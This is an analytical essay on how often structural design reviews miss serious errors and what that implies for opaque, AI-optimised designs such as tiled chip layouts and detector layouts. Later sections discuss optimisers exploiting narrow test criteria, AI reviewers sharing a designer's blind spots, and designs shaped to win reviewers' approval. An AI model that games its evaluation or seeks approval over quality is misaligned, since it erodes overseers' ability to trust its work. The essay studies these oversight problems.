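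These experiments show that working separately is not enough to make mistakes independent. An owner should therefore not multiply two reviewers' miss rates, as the 1.0% figure does, without a specific reason to think the reviewers would miss different things. The experiments don't measure the blind spots of structural reviewers, though. The students and the AI systems wrote small programs rather than checking someone else's design, so the figure of one fifth remains a guess.

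### How many checks are worth paying for

In models that weigh the cost of checking against the cost of failure, the best number of checks is usually only one or two. Ren reports that Nowak reached this result by treating checks as independent and giving each one a cost. Stewart and Melchers simulated the design of a steel rafter and found that one to three checks, most often two, made the design about as reliable as an error-free one. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989), also on a steel rafter, recommends a thorough self-check and an overview check, plus one independent check if a failure would be catastrophic.

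Each check leaves fewer errors for the next one to find. Suppose a check costs $20,000 and an error that survives costs $2 million on average, counting the many that do no harm. With the 10% error rate and independent checks, the first check saves $140,000 per design, the second $42,000 and the third $12,600, which is less than the third check costs.

If the second reviewer shares the first's blind spot, the second check saves only $17,500, so the owner should not buy it. The weaker reviewer, whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would save $30,000. A blind spot is therefore a better reason to buy a different kind of check than to buy another of the same kind.

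Ren points out that most of these modelling studies cover a single structural element or a very simple structure, whereas the fatal errors at the Hyatt, in Miami and on the I-35W bridge were all in connections. In Ren's simulation of a floor slab, human influences raised the calculated probability of failure in 22% of cases when there were no checks and in 7.4% when there was a check after every task. This large reduction depends on the simple probabilities that the model uses to represent checking.

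### When the review finds very little

The detection rate could be far below 70% if, for example, the reviewers cannot follow how the design works. At 10%, they find 10 of the 100 errors and pass 990 designs, 90 of them faulty. The residual hazard is 9.1%, only slightly below the 10% the owner would face without a review.

A more reliable designer can make up for a weaker review. The last column of the table shows how low the designer's error rate must be to keep the hazard at 3.2%, as in the first example.

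| Detection rate | Hazard if 10% of designs contain an error | Error rate that leaves a 3.2% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 25% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 3.2% |

A designer who makes a serious error in 3.6% of designs (1 in 28), checked by a reviewer who catches 10% of such errors, leaves the owner no worse off than a designer with a 10% error rate and a good reviewer. Nearly all of the assurance then comes from the designer's low error rate, so the owner needs evidence that the rate is that low.

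### How anyone could know that a designer rarely errs

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a designer's clean record proves. If the designer's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* designs in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A run of *n* designs without an error therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

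This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against treating an operation as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A designer would need about 84 designs without a serious error to support an error rate of 3.6%, and 300 to support a rate of 1%.

The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. If a firm moves from designing offices to designing stadiums, or changes its software, the error rate estimated from its record may no longer apply. Designs that reuse the same details are not independent, because the same mistake can appear in all of them.

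Someone also has to confirm that the 84 designs were sound. If the examiners find only 70% of serious errors, they need a clean result on about 120 designs to support the same claim. If they find only 10%, they need 840, and a clean result on 84 would still allow an error rate as high as 36%. A review that misses too many errors to protect the owner therefore can't show that the designer seldom makes mistakes. The examiners would have to use a better method than the reviewers did, such as physical tests or a much more thorough analysis.

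Putting both the upper limit for the error rate and a cautious detection rate into the formula would make the result more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem for calculations that combine several such limits.

Littlewood and Strigini use a different formula for the record of a design method. If an observer starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance of success next time is

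(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 26 sound designs this gives 27/28, which corresponds to an error rate of 3.6%. This takes 26 designs rather than 84 because it is a best estimate, not a 95% limit. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, since it assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

### The limits of testing

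Testing the finished product doesn't require finding errors by reading, but it becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of civil aircraft, whose critical systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, they calculate that it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the test would have to last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

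A shorter test is enough only for someone who already has strong grounds for trusting the program, and those grounds need their own evidence. Combining several programs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that the programs fail independently.

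Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the subject about twenty years after their original paper. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and its answer key were right. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting the common reading that they had set a fixed number.

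A large firm could gather 84 thoroughly examined designs. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 with no serious errors to show that no more than 1 design in 100,000 contains one.

### From a hidden error to a collapse

Many serious errors never cause a collapse, so the owner still has to multiply the residual hazard of 3.2% by the chance that a hidden error causes one. If 1 in 20 hidden errors does, the chance of collapse is 0.16%, or about 1 structure in 600. If half do, it is 1.6%.

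That chance depends on the safety margin and on redundancy, meaning other parts that can take over the load when one fails. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has nothing comparable to a structure's safety margin. The Miami footbridge had no redundancy, and at the Hyatt the neighbouring connections were too weak to carry the extra load. Adding a second load path lowers the risk from undetected errors, unless the same error weakens both paths.

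The difference between serious errors and collapses also matters when a designer cites standing structures as proof of a low error rate. Suppose 84 of them have stood for their full intended lives. By the rule of three, the collapse rate is probably no higher than 3.6%. But if only 1 serious error in 20 leads to collapse, the same record is compatible with serious errors in as many as 71% of the designs.

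## What the record implies for designs that reviewers cannot follow

The designers of every structure described so far could explain how it should work, even when they were wrong. Some engineers and physicists now have designs that nobody could explain at first. A program searches an enormous number of layouts and keeps the one that performs best in simulation, and people study it afterwards. The best-documented examples are radio-chip components and gravitational-wave detectors. These are not structural designs, but a structural design could be produced the same way, and its reviewer would have the same difficulty understanding it.

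### Radio chips built from tiles

A radio chip contains small metal shapes, called passives, that carry signals between its transistors. Engineers usually assemble them from textbook parts such as coils and straight lines. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead starts from the performance it wants, divides the area into a grid of square tiles, and uses a program to search for which tiles to fill with metal. The program is often a genetic algorithm, which tests a batch of layouts, keeps the better ones, alters them and tests again. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles has about 10⁹⁷ possible patterns, so the program can test only a tiny fraction of them.

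The finished shapes look like QR codes. According to Princeton University (2025), the group's layouts often "defy intuition but outperform traditional chips". Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, write that how the shapes work "has received little study". Engineers can see every tile, and a simulator that solves the equations of electromagnetism predicts how the whole shape will respond, but they usually can't say which tiles do what. If a finished chip performs worse than the simulator predicted, they have no established way to find out why.

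The Princeton shapes occupy a single layer of metal. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes newer search algorithms that use several layers at once, which makes the chips smaller and faster and presumably makes their designs harder to follow.

### Detector layouts that took months to explain

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by comparing laser light from two 4 km arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 layouts (59 by another count in the paper) that beat a next-generation human design in simulation. The researchers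 had re-tuned the human design for each task to make the comparison fair.

They explain three of these layouts in detail, after removing parts that made little difference until they could recognise familiar principles. In the layout for studying merging neutron stars, this halved the sensitivity, so the explanation applies to a noticeably worse design than the one the program found.

Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first results were "really not comprehensible by people". He and his colleagues took months to understand one layout, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. They concluded that the ring probably relied on a theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Many of the program's other tricks remain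 "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

These designs are only partly opaque. The drawing shows every mirror, and with enough work people have explained some of the layouts. But a reviewer with 20 hours, the usual allowance on a 400-hour building job, would be little better off than if nobody could explain them.

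AI-generated designs don't have to stay opaque, either. In February 2026 the University of Tübingen reported that Mario Krenn's group had an AI system that writes readable code for a family of quantum experiments, so a physicist can read the general rule instead of working out each result separately. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn still expect that new tools for interpreting the detector layouts "will be essential".

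### The argument from buildings to opaque designs

Someone who has read about the Hyatt and the Miami footbridge might reason as follows:

1. Reviewers miss serious errors even in designs that they could have understood.
2. Reviewers find many of the errors that they do find by understanding how the design works.
3. A review of an opaque design, with the same time and skill, will therefore find a smaller share of its serious errors.

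The first premise is true, since even a careful outside checker probably misses between 10 and 60% of serious errors. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if reviewers caught every error in ordinary designs, they would catch fewer in designs they couldn't understand. The failures of ordinary review matter because they show that reviewers already miss serious errors, which leaves little margin for missing more.

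The argument depends on the second premise, which has less evidence behind it. Some warning signs can be noticed without understanding the design. Anyone could see that the Hartford roof sagged twice as much as predicted, or that the Miami footbridge was cracking. Other errors are visible only to someone who can follow the forces through the structure. To understand the extra load on the nut in the Hyatt walkways, a reviewer had to see that the upper walkway was holding up the lower one. Nobody has counted how many of the errors that reviewers catch belong to each group.

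The answer makes a large difference. Suppose again that 10% of designs contain a serious error and that a reviewer finds 70% of those errors in ordinary designs. The table shows what happens when the design is opaque and the reviewer misses every error that can be found only by understanding the design.

| Share of finds that depend on understanding | Detection rate for the opaque design | Chance of a serious error after a pass |
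|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 35% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 14% | 8.7% |

A reader who accepts the top half of the table can treat a design's opacity as a nuisance, but one who accepts the bottom row should give almost no weight to a passed review.

### How much checking needs understanding

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that people can come to trust a method without knowing how it works. But it grants that trust is easier to establish in a transparent method, because people can work out the conditions in which it will be reliable. Those conditions were the problem at Tacoma Narrows. The theory had worked for heavier bridges, and only someone who understood why could have said where it would stop working.

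Krenn's group has an example of the opposite. One of its programs proposed a way to entangle two particles of light, or link their quantum states, even though they had never interacted. The layout looked nothing like the standard one. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. A separate mathematical analysis showed that he was mistaken and the design would work, and in December 2024 a team in China confirmed this by building it. An owner can't test a full-size stadium in a laboratory before building it.

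The example also shows how a reviewer's sense that something looks wrong can mislead them about an unfamiliar design. Adhikari said that if students had brought him the layout with the three-kilometre ring, he would have called it ridiculous. Both designs were good, and both experts would have raised false alarms. Reviewers of ordinary buildings rely heavily on this sense because they don't have time to recalculate everything. With an unfamiliar kind of design, they either object to nearly everything, which makes their objections uninformative, or learn to stop objecting.

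Chip designers expect the same trouble. In *Academia x Industry*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta and two American universities, describe how a reviewer normally traces the reasons behind a design and compares it with familiar ones. They write that these methods "break down" when a correct design follows no pattern that people recognise. This is the judgement of experienced engineers, who give no measurements.

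Understanding a design is also useful after the review. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that successful verification doesn't show that anyone understands the result, and argues that understanding is valuable even when verification doesn't need it. Structures are a good example because owners keep changing them. Minnesota thickened the deck of the I-35W bridge ten years after it opened. An owner who wanted to do that to a bridge whose design nobody understood wouldn't know which part was closest to its limit, and would have to test the whole design again.

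### A reviewer tested on the tiled chips

Zhou and Sengupta ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring what a reviewer can learn from an opaque design. Their reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, had no calculator or simulator and could not run code. This was an important disadvantage compared with the design program, which could simulate every layout it tried.

The model received each layout as rows of text, with a table showing how simple shapes such as a straight line or a corner behave. It had to describe an equivalent circuit (a network of ordinary electrical parts that would behave like the layout) and predict the layout's response. The researchers compared its answers with a full simulation. In a second set of tasks, seven layouts had failed their specifications, and the model tried to repair them by changing at most twelve tiles.

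| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say which pieces of metal connect to which | Right for 22 of 22 layouts, apart from one missed island of a single tile |
| Name the frequency an optimised layout was meant for | Within 15% for 3 of 8 |
| Find the frequencies at which looped layouts block the signal | Found all 7 within 15%, with 1 false alarm |
| Predict whether an edit would raise or lower the losses | Right for 21 of 26 |
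| Repair a failing layout before seeing a simulation of any edit | 2 of 7 |
| Repair a failing layout with up to five simulations | 5 of 7 |

The model could trace every connection in a layout and still be badly wrong about the frequency it was designed for. It predicted 55 to 90 GHz for all five of the 40 GHz designs. A structural reviewer could similarly follow each load path from the roof to the ground without knowing how much snow the roof could carry. Most of the prediction error came from the circuit the model had inferred, with less coming from its arithmetic. The computer analysis of the Hartford roof had the same weakness, because its calculations were correct but were done on the wrong structure.

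The reviewer did better on layouts that nobody had optimised. Its average error was 0.30 for optimised layouts and 0.15 for randomly filled ones, compared with about 0.8 for a blind guess. This is what one would expect if an optimiser uses small effects that simple rules leave out. But the two groups had only eight and five layouts, and repeating a reading could change the error for one layout by as much as 0.18, so the difference may be partly luck.

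Zhou and Sengupta also considered whether the model had really followed the circuit. They cite two studies from November 2026 in which language models read the internal numbers of small neural networks. One, which used the same Claude model, found that it mostly did arithmetic on the first and last layers and drew on its familiarity with common datasets. The other found that its model mostly read the first layer. A building reviewer who worked like this would check the roof and the foundations and assume the rest. The chip results look somewhat better, because the circuits the model described ran from one end of the layout to the other, and it could also read random layouts unlike any in a textbook.

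The experiment has large gaps as a model of engineering review. The reviewer knew that all seven layouts in the repair task had failed, whereas a real reviewer has to find out which designs are faulty. The task included no sound designs, so the results give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The researchers didn't test whether random edits with the same five simulations would have repaired as many layouts. They also treated the simulator's results as correct, which no structural engineer should do after Sleipner without a second estimate. The planted-error test suggested earlier for ordinary buildings could also include optimised designs. The difference between the detection rates for ordinary and optimised designs would replace the guesses in the table above.

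### Haste and narrow scope

A good objection to using the disasters as evidence here is that most of those reviews failed because of haste, divided responsibility or a narrow scope. Better understanding would not have helped the reviewers at the Hyatt or in Miami, who never checked the part that failed.

This is largely right, so the argument has to rest on what reviewers need to find errors, not on a list of collapses. But reviewers of opaque designs will also have deadlines and fees, and the usual cure, more time, will help them less. In the simple formula given earlier for checking time, a reviewer who finds half the errors in 20 hours finds 75% in 40. If opacity makes every error ten times as slow to find, the same reviewer finds 7% in 20 hours and 13% in 40. An owner who pays for the extra 20 hours then gets another 6% of the errors found, instead of another 25%.

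An AI designer might remove one cause of past failures. If one system designs the beams, the rods and the connections between them, no fabricator can mistake another firm's sketch for a finished design. But a similar misunderstanding can still arise between the system and the people who tell it what to design.

### A better designer with an incomplete brief

A stronger designer may also make fewer errors, and the break-even calculation showed how far that could compensate for a weak review. It's quite plausible that AI systems will make few enough of the errors that account for most of this history, such as a missing calculation or a load in the wrong place, to make up the difference. But to know that they did, the owner would need a long record of thoroughly examined designs, and people don't yet know how to examine an opaque design thoroughly.

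A designer that rarely makes ordinary mistakes can still miss requirements that nobody gave it. Krenn and colleagues ran into two such requirements. The first came up in how their program scored each detector, which was at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program produced what they call "pathological solutions", with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. These layouts met the test but would have been poor detectors. Similarly, a roof that a program had optimised against eight wind directions could be weakest between them.

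The other problem was that heat in a mirror's coating makes the surface jitter, and the main search had left this noise out. When the researchers calculated it for their simplified layouts, those with very short light paths had "unacceptably high" noise. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again. They had also needed to penalise layouts with too much laser power, which would have distorted the mirrors or damaged the light sensors. Each of these corrections depended on a physicist thinking of the problem.

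The researchers did think of them, which is encouraging, and you can calculate the noise from a layout's mirrors without understanding the layout. However, they made that calculation after simplifying the designs by hand. It is hard to say how much they would have caught in the original designs.

Krenn and colleagues think their approach can work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a fast and reliable simulator, and a well-defined objective. Buildings easily meet the first condition and usually meet the second, but their objective is harder to define. A human engineer designing the library's viewing platform knows without being told that readers dislike a floor that bounces, that an inspector has to be able to reach the connections, and that someone needs room to turn a spanner. Lee and colleagues describe the same kind of unwritten knowledge in chip companies, much of it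 known only to experienced engineers, and warn that AI systems without it will "make decisions that violate unstated assumptions".

### AI reviewers

The strongest objection is that AI systems can also review designs. In Zhou and Sengupta's experiment, the model took about 16 minutes to read one chip layout, at a cost of $2.20. If checking a bridge joint took about as much work, an AI system could have checked all 112 main joints of the I-35W bridge for around $250. At that price, there would be no reason to check only a sample of the joints or to leave them out of the review.

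An AI reviewer could also help human reviewers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike observes that people are not very good at finding bugs in computer code, but can much more easily judge whether something is a bug once an AI system has pointed it out. Likewise, engineers should find it much easier to confirm that a plate is undersized once an AI system has flagged it. An AI reviewer might also make the design easier to understand. The equivalent circuits in the chip experiment are explanations that an engineer can check, and some were accurate enough to guide a successful repair.

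But an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as an AI designer. In the programming experiment described earlier, even AI systems from different companies made the same mistake, and two copies of one system would probably do so more often. Lee and colleagues report that chip and software teams are already letting AI write both the design and its tests, although engineers have long kept the two jobs separate so that one misunderstanding can't get into both. If an AI designer treats an unbraced bar as braced at its midpoint, a reviewer built on the same model may well do the same.

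Leike's point also has a limit when the design is opaque. A person can quickly judge a report that a plate is half as thick as it should be, but a report that forty members interact badly in a north-east wind may be as hard to judge as the design itself. And when the AI reviewer reports nothing, the person can't tell whether the design is sound or the reviewer missed an error.

The benefits of AI review will probably outweigh the harm from opacity when a design is only partly opaque and its requirements are complete. An AI check of every joint should catch errors like the fatal ones at the Hyatt, in Miami and on the I-35W bridge. We have much less reason to expect an AI reviewer to notice a missing requirement, because it would be working from the same brief as the designer.

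### Margin that nobody planned

Buildings hardly ever collapse, even though checks miss many errors, but that record doesn't show that opaque designs will be safe. Collapses are rare partly because of the safety margin in the building code, which would apply to any designer, and partly because buildings have extra strength that nobody planned, which an optimiser would remove.

The library platform shows how. Its 20 mm rods only just met the code. Many engineers would have rounded up to 25 mm, because the workshop had that size in stock or because the thinner rod looked flimsy. A 25 mm rod can carry about 115 kN. The table compares the two sizes if the final drawings show only two rods by mistake:

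| Rod | Capacity | Load with two rods and a full crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm, just enough for the code | 74 kN | 100 kN | The platform falls |
| 25 mm, rounded up | 115 kN | 100 kN | The platform stands |

The extra steel would have saved the platform, even though the engineer who rounded up wasn't thinking about missing rods. A program told to use as little steel as the code allows would choose the 20 mm rod every time. A hidden error would then be more likely to cause a collapse, even if errors became no more common.

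An owner can set the program to leave more margin, but nobody knows how much to specify, because nobody knows how much unplanned strength ordinary buildings have. The collapse record comes from buildings that had this unplanned strength, so it is a poor guide to buildings that lack it.

### The dispute over checking and designing

AI safety researchers have argued for years about the more general question of whether checking work is much easier than doing it. If it is, people can give difficult problems to AI systems that are better at solving them and check the results. Otherwise, people may accept bad work without noticing.

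Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is the best-known defender of the optimistic view, which he has summarised as "verification is easier than generation". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives his best guess that Christiano finds checking "generally 'easy' in some sense", which would imply that "delegation is fundamentally viable". Wentworth doubts this, citing the ordinary goods in his own house. A buyer can tell at once whether a keyboard types, but not whether its shape will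 hurt the user's wrists after five years. He thinks people will manage to delegate whatever is easy to check, but that some of the most important properties won't be easy to check.

Wentworth also objects to the popular use of a computer science conjecture, that P does not equal NP, to argue that checking is easier than solving. The conjecture implies this only for some problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that is sure to stop, but no general method can tell whether any given program will.

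People who agree with Christiano answer that checking work only has to be easier than doing it. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against their view only if building a better refrigerator is easier than spotting the flaw. They add that reviewers can always reject a design they don't understand. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop, for example, can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

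Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic than either. He argues that people cannot inspect the plans of a far more capable AI system and tell whether the results will be good. The plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand, and the system can consider options that would never occur to them.

The Hyatt connection fits both Wentworth's view and Christiano's. Measuring its strength was far harder than designing a conventional connection for the same load would have been. But a reviewer didn't need to know the strength to send the drawing back for its missing calculation.

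Christiano's side is more convincing for buildings than for some other things people might want from AI, because a designer can choose a form that is easy to analyse, and a reviewer with the authority to insist on one doesn't have to check anything harder. The owner gives up some performance, as Krenn and colleagues did when they halved the sensitivity of a detector in order to explain it. If only an opaque design will do the job, refusing it means leaving the job undone.

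### Designs made to win approval

A reviewer also needs to know whether the designer was trying to produce a good structure or to win the reviewer's approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommend caution about AI systems that model people, including what they prefer or tend to approve of. They give the example of an AI system asked to design a city's public transport. If the system produces a plan that people like without modeling people, their approval is fairly independent evidence that the plan is good. If it does model people, the plan may be better at winning their approval than at serving the city.

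Aneha's falsified calculations are a human version of this. He knew which pages the checkers would look at and made those pages agree. A program with information about steel, concrete and gravity but none about building officials couldn't have done this on purpose, although an optimiser can still exploit a weak test by accident, as the detector program did with its narrow peaks.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that models of people are hard to avoid. People struggle to specify what they want, so many researchers would rather have AI systems learn it from human behaviour. Close human oversight also tends to teach a system about its overseers. A program that designs viewing platforms probably needs to know less about people than most systems do, perhaps only how much a crowd weighs and how people walk, but someone would then have to remember to specify that the floor must not bounce.

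## Which safeguards would have worked without understanding the design

An owner who can't find a reviewer who understands a design can still test the finished structure under load, measure it, add a backup or pay another team to analyse it. The table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have caught the error in the earlier cases, or contained it before it killed anyone. These judgements were made in hindsight, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards would have worked.

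| Safeguard | Would probably have worked | Would probably have failed | Needs someone who understands the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale load test | Hyatt, Sleipner A | Citicorp, Tacoma Narrows, perhaps I-35W | No |
| Separate analysis | Sleipner A, Hartford, Miami | Tacoma Narrows | Partly, to build a model from the drawings |
| Second load path | Hyatt and Miami, if it did not repeat the weak detail | Tacoma Narrows | No, only the loads |
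| Extra margin | Miami, if large enough | Hyatt, Tacoma Narrows | No |
| Stopping when measurements depart from predictions | Hartford, Miami, Tacoma Narrows | Hyatt | No, if someone sets the limits beforehand |
| Questions from outsiders | Hyatt and Citicorp, if a calculation had been the answer | Any case where nobody asks | Not to ask, but usually to answer |
| Confidential reporting | None directly, though it can warn other designers | Most structures already under way | No |
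| Machine-checked proof | Hyatt, I-35W | Citicorp, Tacoma Narrows | No, only the requirements |
| AI reviewer | Errors in written calculations | Many errors in drawings | Not to run it, but often to judge its findings |

### Loading the finished structure

A load test requires someone who knows how much weight a structure should carry and where, but nobody who can explain the design. At the Hyatt it would have exposed the weak connections almost at once. By the National Bureau of Standards figures, the design crowd for the two walkways that fell comes to about 88 tonnes, which a crew could have laid out as sandbags. Each fourth-floor connection already carried about 82 kN from the walkways' own weight, and the full test would have added 107 kN:

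82 + 107 = 189 kN

The connections could hold 83 kN on average. The 63 people on the walkways during the collapse weighed about 4.5 tonnes, a twentieth of the test load. The walkways would almost certainly have fallen early in the test, with nobody underneath if the crew had cleared the atrium.

The result of a load test depends on how much load the crew adds. With the original single rods, the connection could hold 91 kN against a design load of 90 kN, so it might have passed a test at the design load, although the code required 151 kN. It would have failed a test at 1.3 times the design load, or 117 kN. The I-35W bridge fell when the force in its critical diagonal was 105% of the design force, so it too might have passed a test at the design load when it opened.

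A test can also destroy the structure it is meant to protect. Lowering the Sleipner A base was in effect a load test, and it revealed the error by sinking the base. At the Hyatt, the fabricator could have run a cheaper test by making one spare box beam and pulling on its rod until the connection gave way. This would have shown that the connection had about a quarter of the required strength.

Some loads are hard to apply in a test. No crew can push on a 59-storey tower with the force of a rare storm, and waiting for one takes too long. If the storm that LeMessurier feared came once in 16 years on average, the tower had only about a 6% chance of facing it in any given year. Sandbags on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have shown that it could carry the weight, but not how it would move in wind. A scale model in a wind tunnel was the better test, and the people running it could see the model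 move without a theory of flutter.

A test on opening day also does not reveal slow damage. Suppose the library platform's 20 mm rods pass a test at 72 kN, and rust then removes 0.1 mm from the surface each year. After 20 years the rods are 16 mm thick and can carry about 47 kN, less than the 50 kN that a full crowd puts on each one. To detect this, the owner would have to repeat the test or measure the rods.

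### A second analysis

A second team can check a structure without knowing why each bar is where it is, as long as it knows where the bar is, what holds its ends and what loads it must carry. At Sleipner A, a team that built its own model with small enough elements would probably have found the error, as would a team at Hartford that built its own model from the drawings. Rerunning the designers' model would probably have repeated the error in both cases.

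The same thing still happens in small buildings. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house whose concrete slab supported walls that were not in line with the walls below. To save time, the designers modelled the masonry walls as thin concrete ones, and the software treated them as stiff beams that helped hold up the slab. As built, the slab had less than half the reinforcement it needed, and it cracked. Nobody had checked the results by hand or had the model independently reviewed.

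Using a different program adds some protection, because the software may contain errors. CROSS (2026) reports that an engineer found a steel section with incorrect properties in an analysis program. Two teams using that program could both have calculated the wrong strength from correct drawings.

When two analyses disagree, the owner may not know which is right. The Miami footbridge suggests a rule that doesn't require finding out: design each joint for the largest force in any of the models. FIGG had a model that put the push along the deck at 8,850 kN, but designed the joint for 4,350 kN. With its own clamping force of 5,490 kN, the rule would have required this much steel across the joint:

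8,850 ÷ 0.9 − 5,490 = 4,340 kN

FIGG provided 1,280 kN. With the lower clamping force that federal engineers later calculated, the extra steel would have raised the joint's capacity to about 7,780 kN, or 95 to 97% of what the code required. The rule would have removed most of the danger without correcting FIGG's misunderstanding.

A second analysis is no help when both teams leave out the same failure mode, as they probably would have done at Tacoma Narrows.

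### Redundancy and extra margin

An engineer can add a second load path without knowing which part of the first is weak, but the second must not have the same weakness.

At the Hyatt, a steel sling under each box beam, strong enough to hold both walkways, would have given the load a reliable alternative path if a connection failed. An engineer could have sized the sling knowing only the weight of the walkways and the crowd. Hanging each end of each beam from two rods instead of one, with the same nuts and washers, would have added strength without providing such a path. On the night of the dance, the most heavily loaded connection would have carried about 47 kN instead of 95, and the walkways would have stayed up. But if one connection had failed for some other reason, the one beside it would have had to carry nearly the whole 95 kN, more than its 83 kN capacity.

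In Miami, a second row of bars would have helped only if each row could carry the whole bridge. If FIGG had split the load between two rows and used the same calculation for both, each would have had the same shortfall in strength, and when one joint slid, its load would have shifted to another that was already too weak. Temporary props under the cracked span would have been a more dependable backup.

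Extra margin means multiplying the calculated load by more than the code requires. For the Miami joint, FIGG would have had to multiply its calculated push by about 2.1 to get enough steel. A factor of 1.5 would have left the joint with about two-thirds of the capacity it needed. At the Hyatt, extra margin could not have helped because nobody had calculated a load for the connection.

### Stopping when measurements are wrong

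A site manager can act on a measurement by comparing it with the prediction. The 30% limit on extra sag suggested earlier for Hartford would have worked even if nobody knew the braces were missing. In Miami, the joint first cracked two weeks before crews moved the span over the road. If the parties had agreed to stop at cracks wider than the usual 0.4 mm, they might have kept the span on the ground, and the rule would certainly have applied by 13 March.

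Such a rule has to state in advance what happens after a warning and who can order it. In both cases the designers received the warning and explained it away. An outside person with authority to clear the area could have cleared it without first persuading the designers about the cause.

Some failures give almost no warning. NBS calculated that the Hyatt walkways sank by at most about half an inch (13 mm) under the weight added after the builders levelled them. It doubted that anyone who noticed would have been concerned, given that the walkways were 120 feet long. Measuring how far a structure bends works best when it bends a good deal before it breaks and someone has worked out how much bending to expect.

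At Tacoma, the designers expected the wind to push the deck sideways, but workers saw it move up and down before the bridge opened. A rule to close the bridge whenever it moved in a way the design had not predicted would have kept people off it but would not have saved the structure.

### Questions and confidential reports

An outsider can ask a useful question without understanding the answer. DeCarolis knew nothing about diagonal winds when he asked LeMessurier about the columns, and if LeMessurier's account is right, a call like that led to the calculation. Hartley asked about the winds directly but received only a promise. In most of these cases, questions failed because the person answering relied on memory or reputation.

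When nobody understands a design, the designer may be unable to explain it but can still simulate a load that an outsider asks about. An outsider can reasonably ask what happens if the wind hits a corner of the building, for example. A number from the simulation is a better answer than reassurance, though its accuracy depends on the simulation.

People who work on a project may be afraid to ask questions openly. In Britain they can report concerns confidentially to CROSS, a scheme run by the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) and the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE). ICE explains that anyone working on a structure can make a report at any stage of its life. A panel of experts comments on the case, and CROSS publishes it without names. According to IStructE, CROSS adapted methods that NASA developed for aviation. IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence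 Reporting System for building safety* (2025) reports that Britain's building safety regulator appointed CROSS in July 2025 as the official voluntary reporting system until at least 2028.

Such a scheme could have warned other engineers about Citicorp's joints in 1978, without naming the bank, instead of leaving them to read about the joints in 1995. It is less suited to stopping work on a particular building, which requires someone to tell the owner or the authorities. Its effect on practice is also uncertain. Livesey finds that the same themes, including poor checking, still recur after twenty years and more than 1,000 published reports. That may mean engineers don't act on the lessons, or only that more of them now report problems.

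### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written so that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. In *Prediction*, an essay on software, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust the system or follow its reasoning.

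Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, so that people can verify far more software. He would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not rule out such crashes on larger inputs, or show that the program calculates the right answer.

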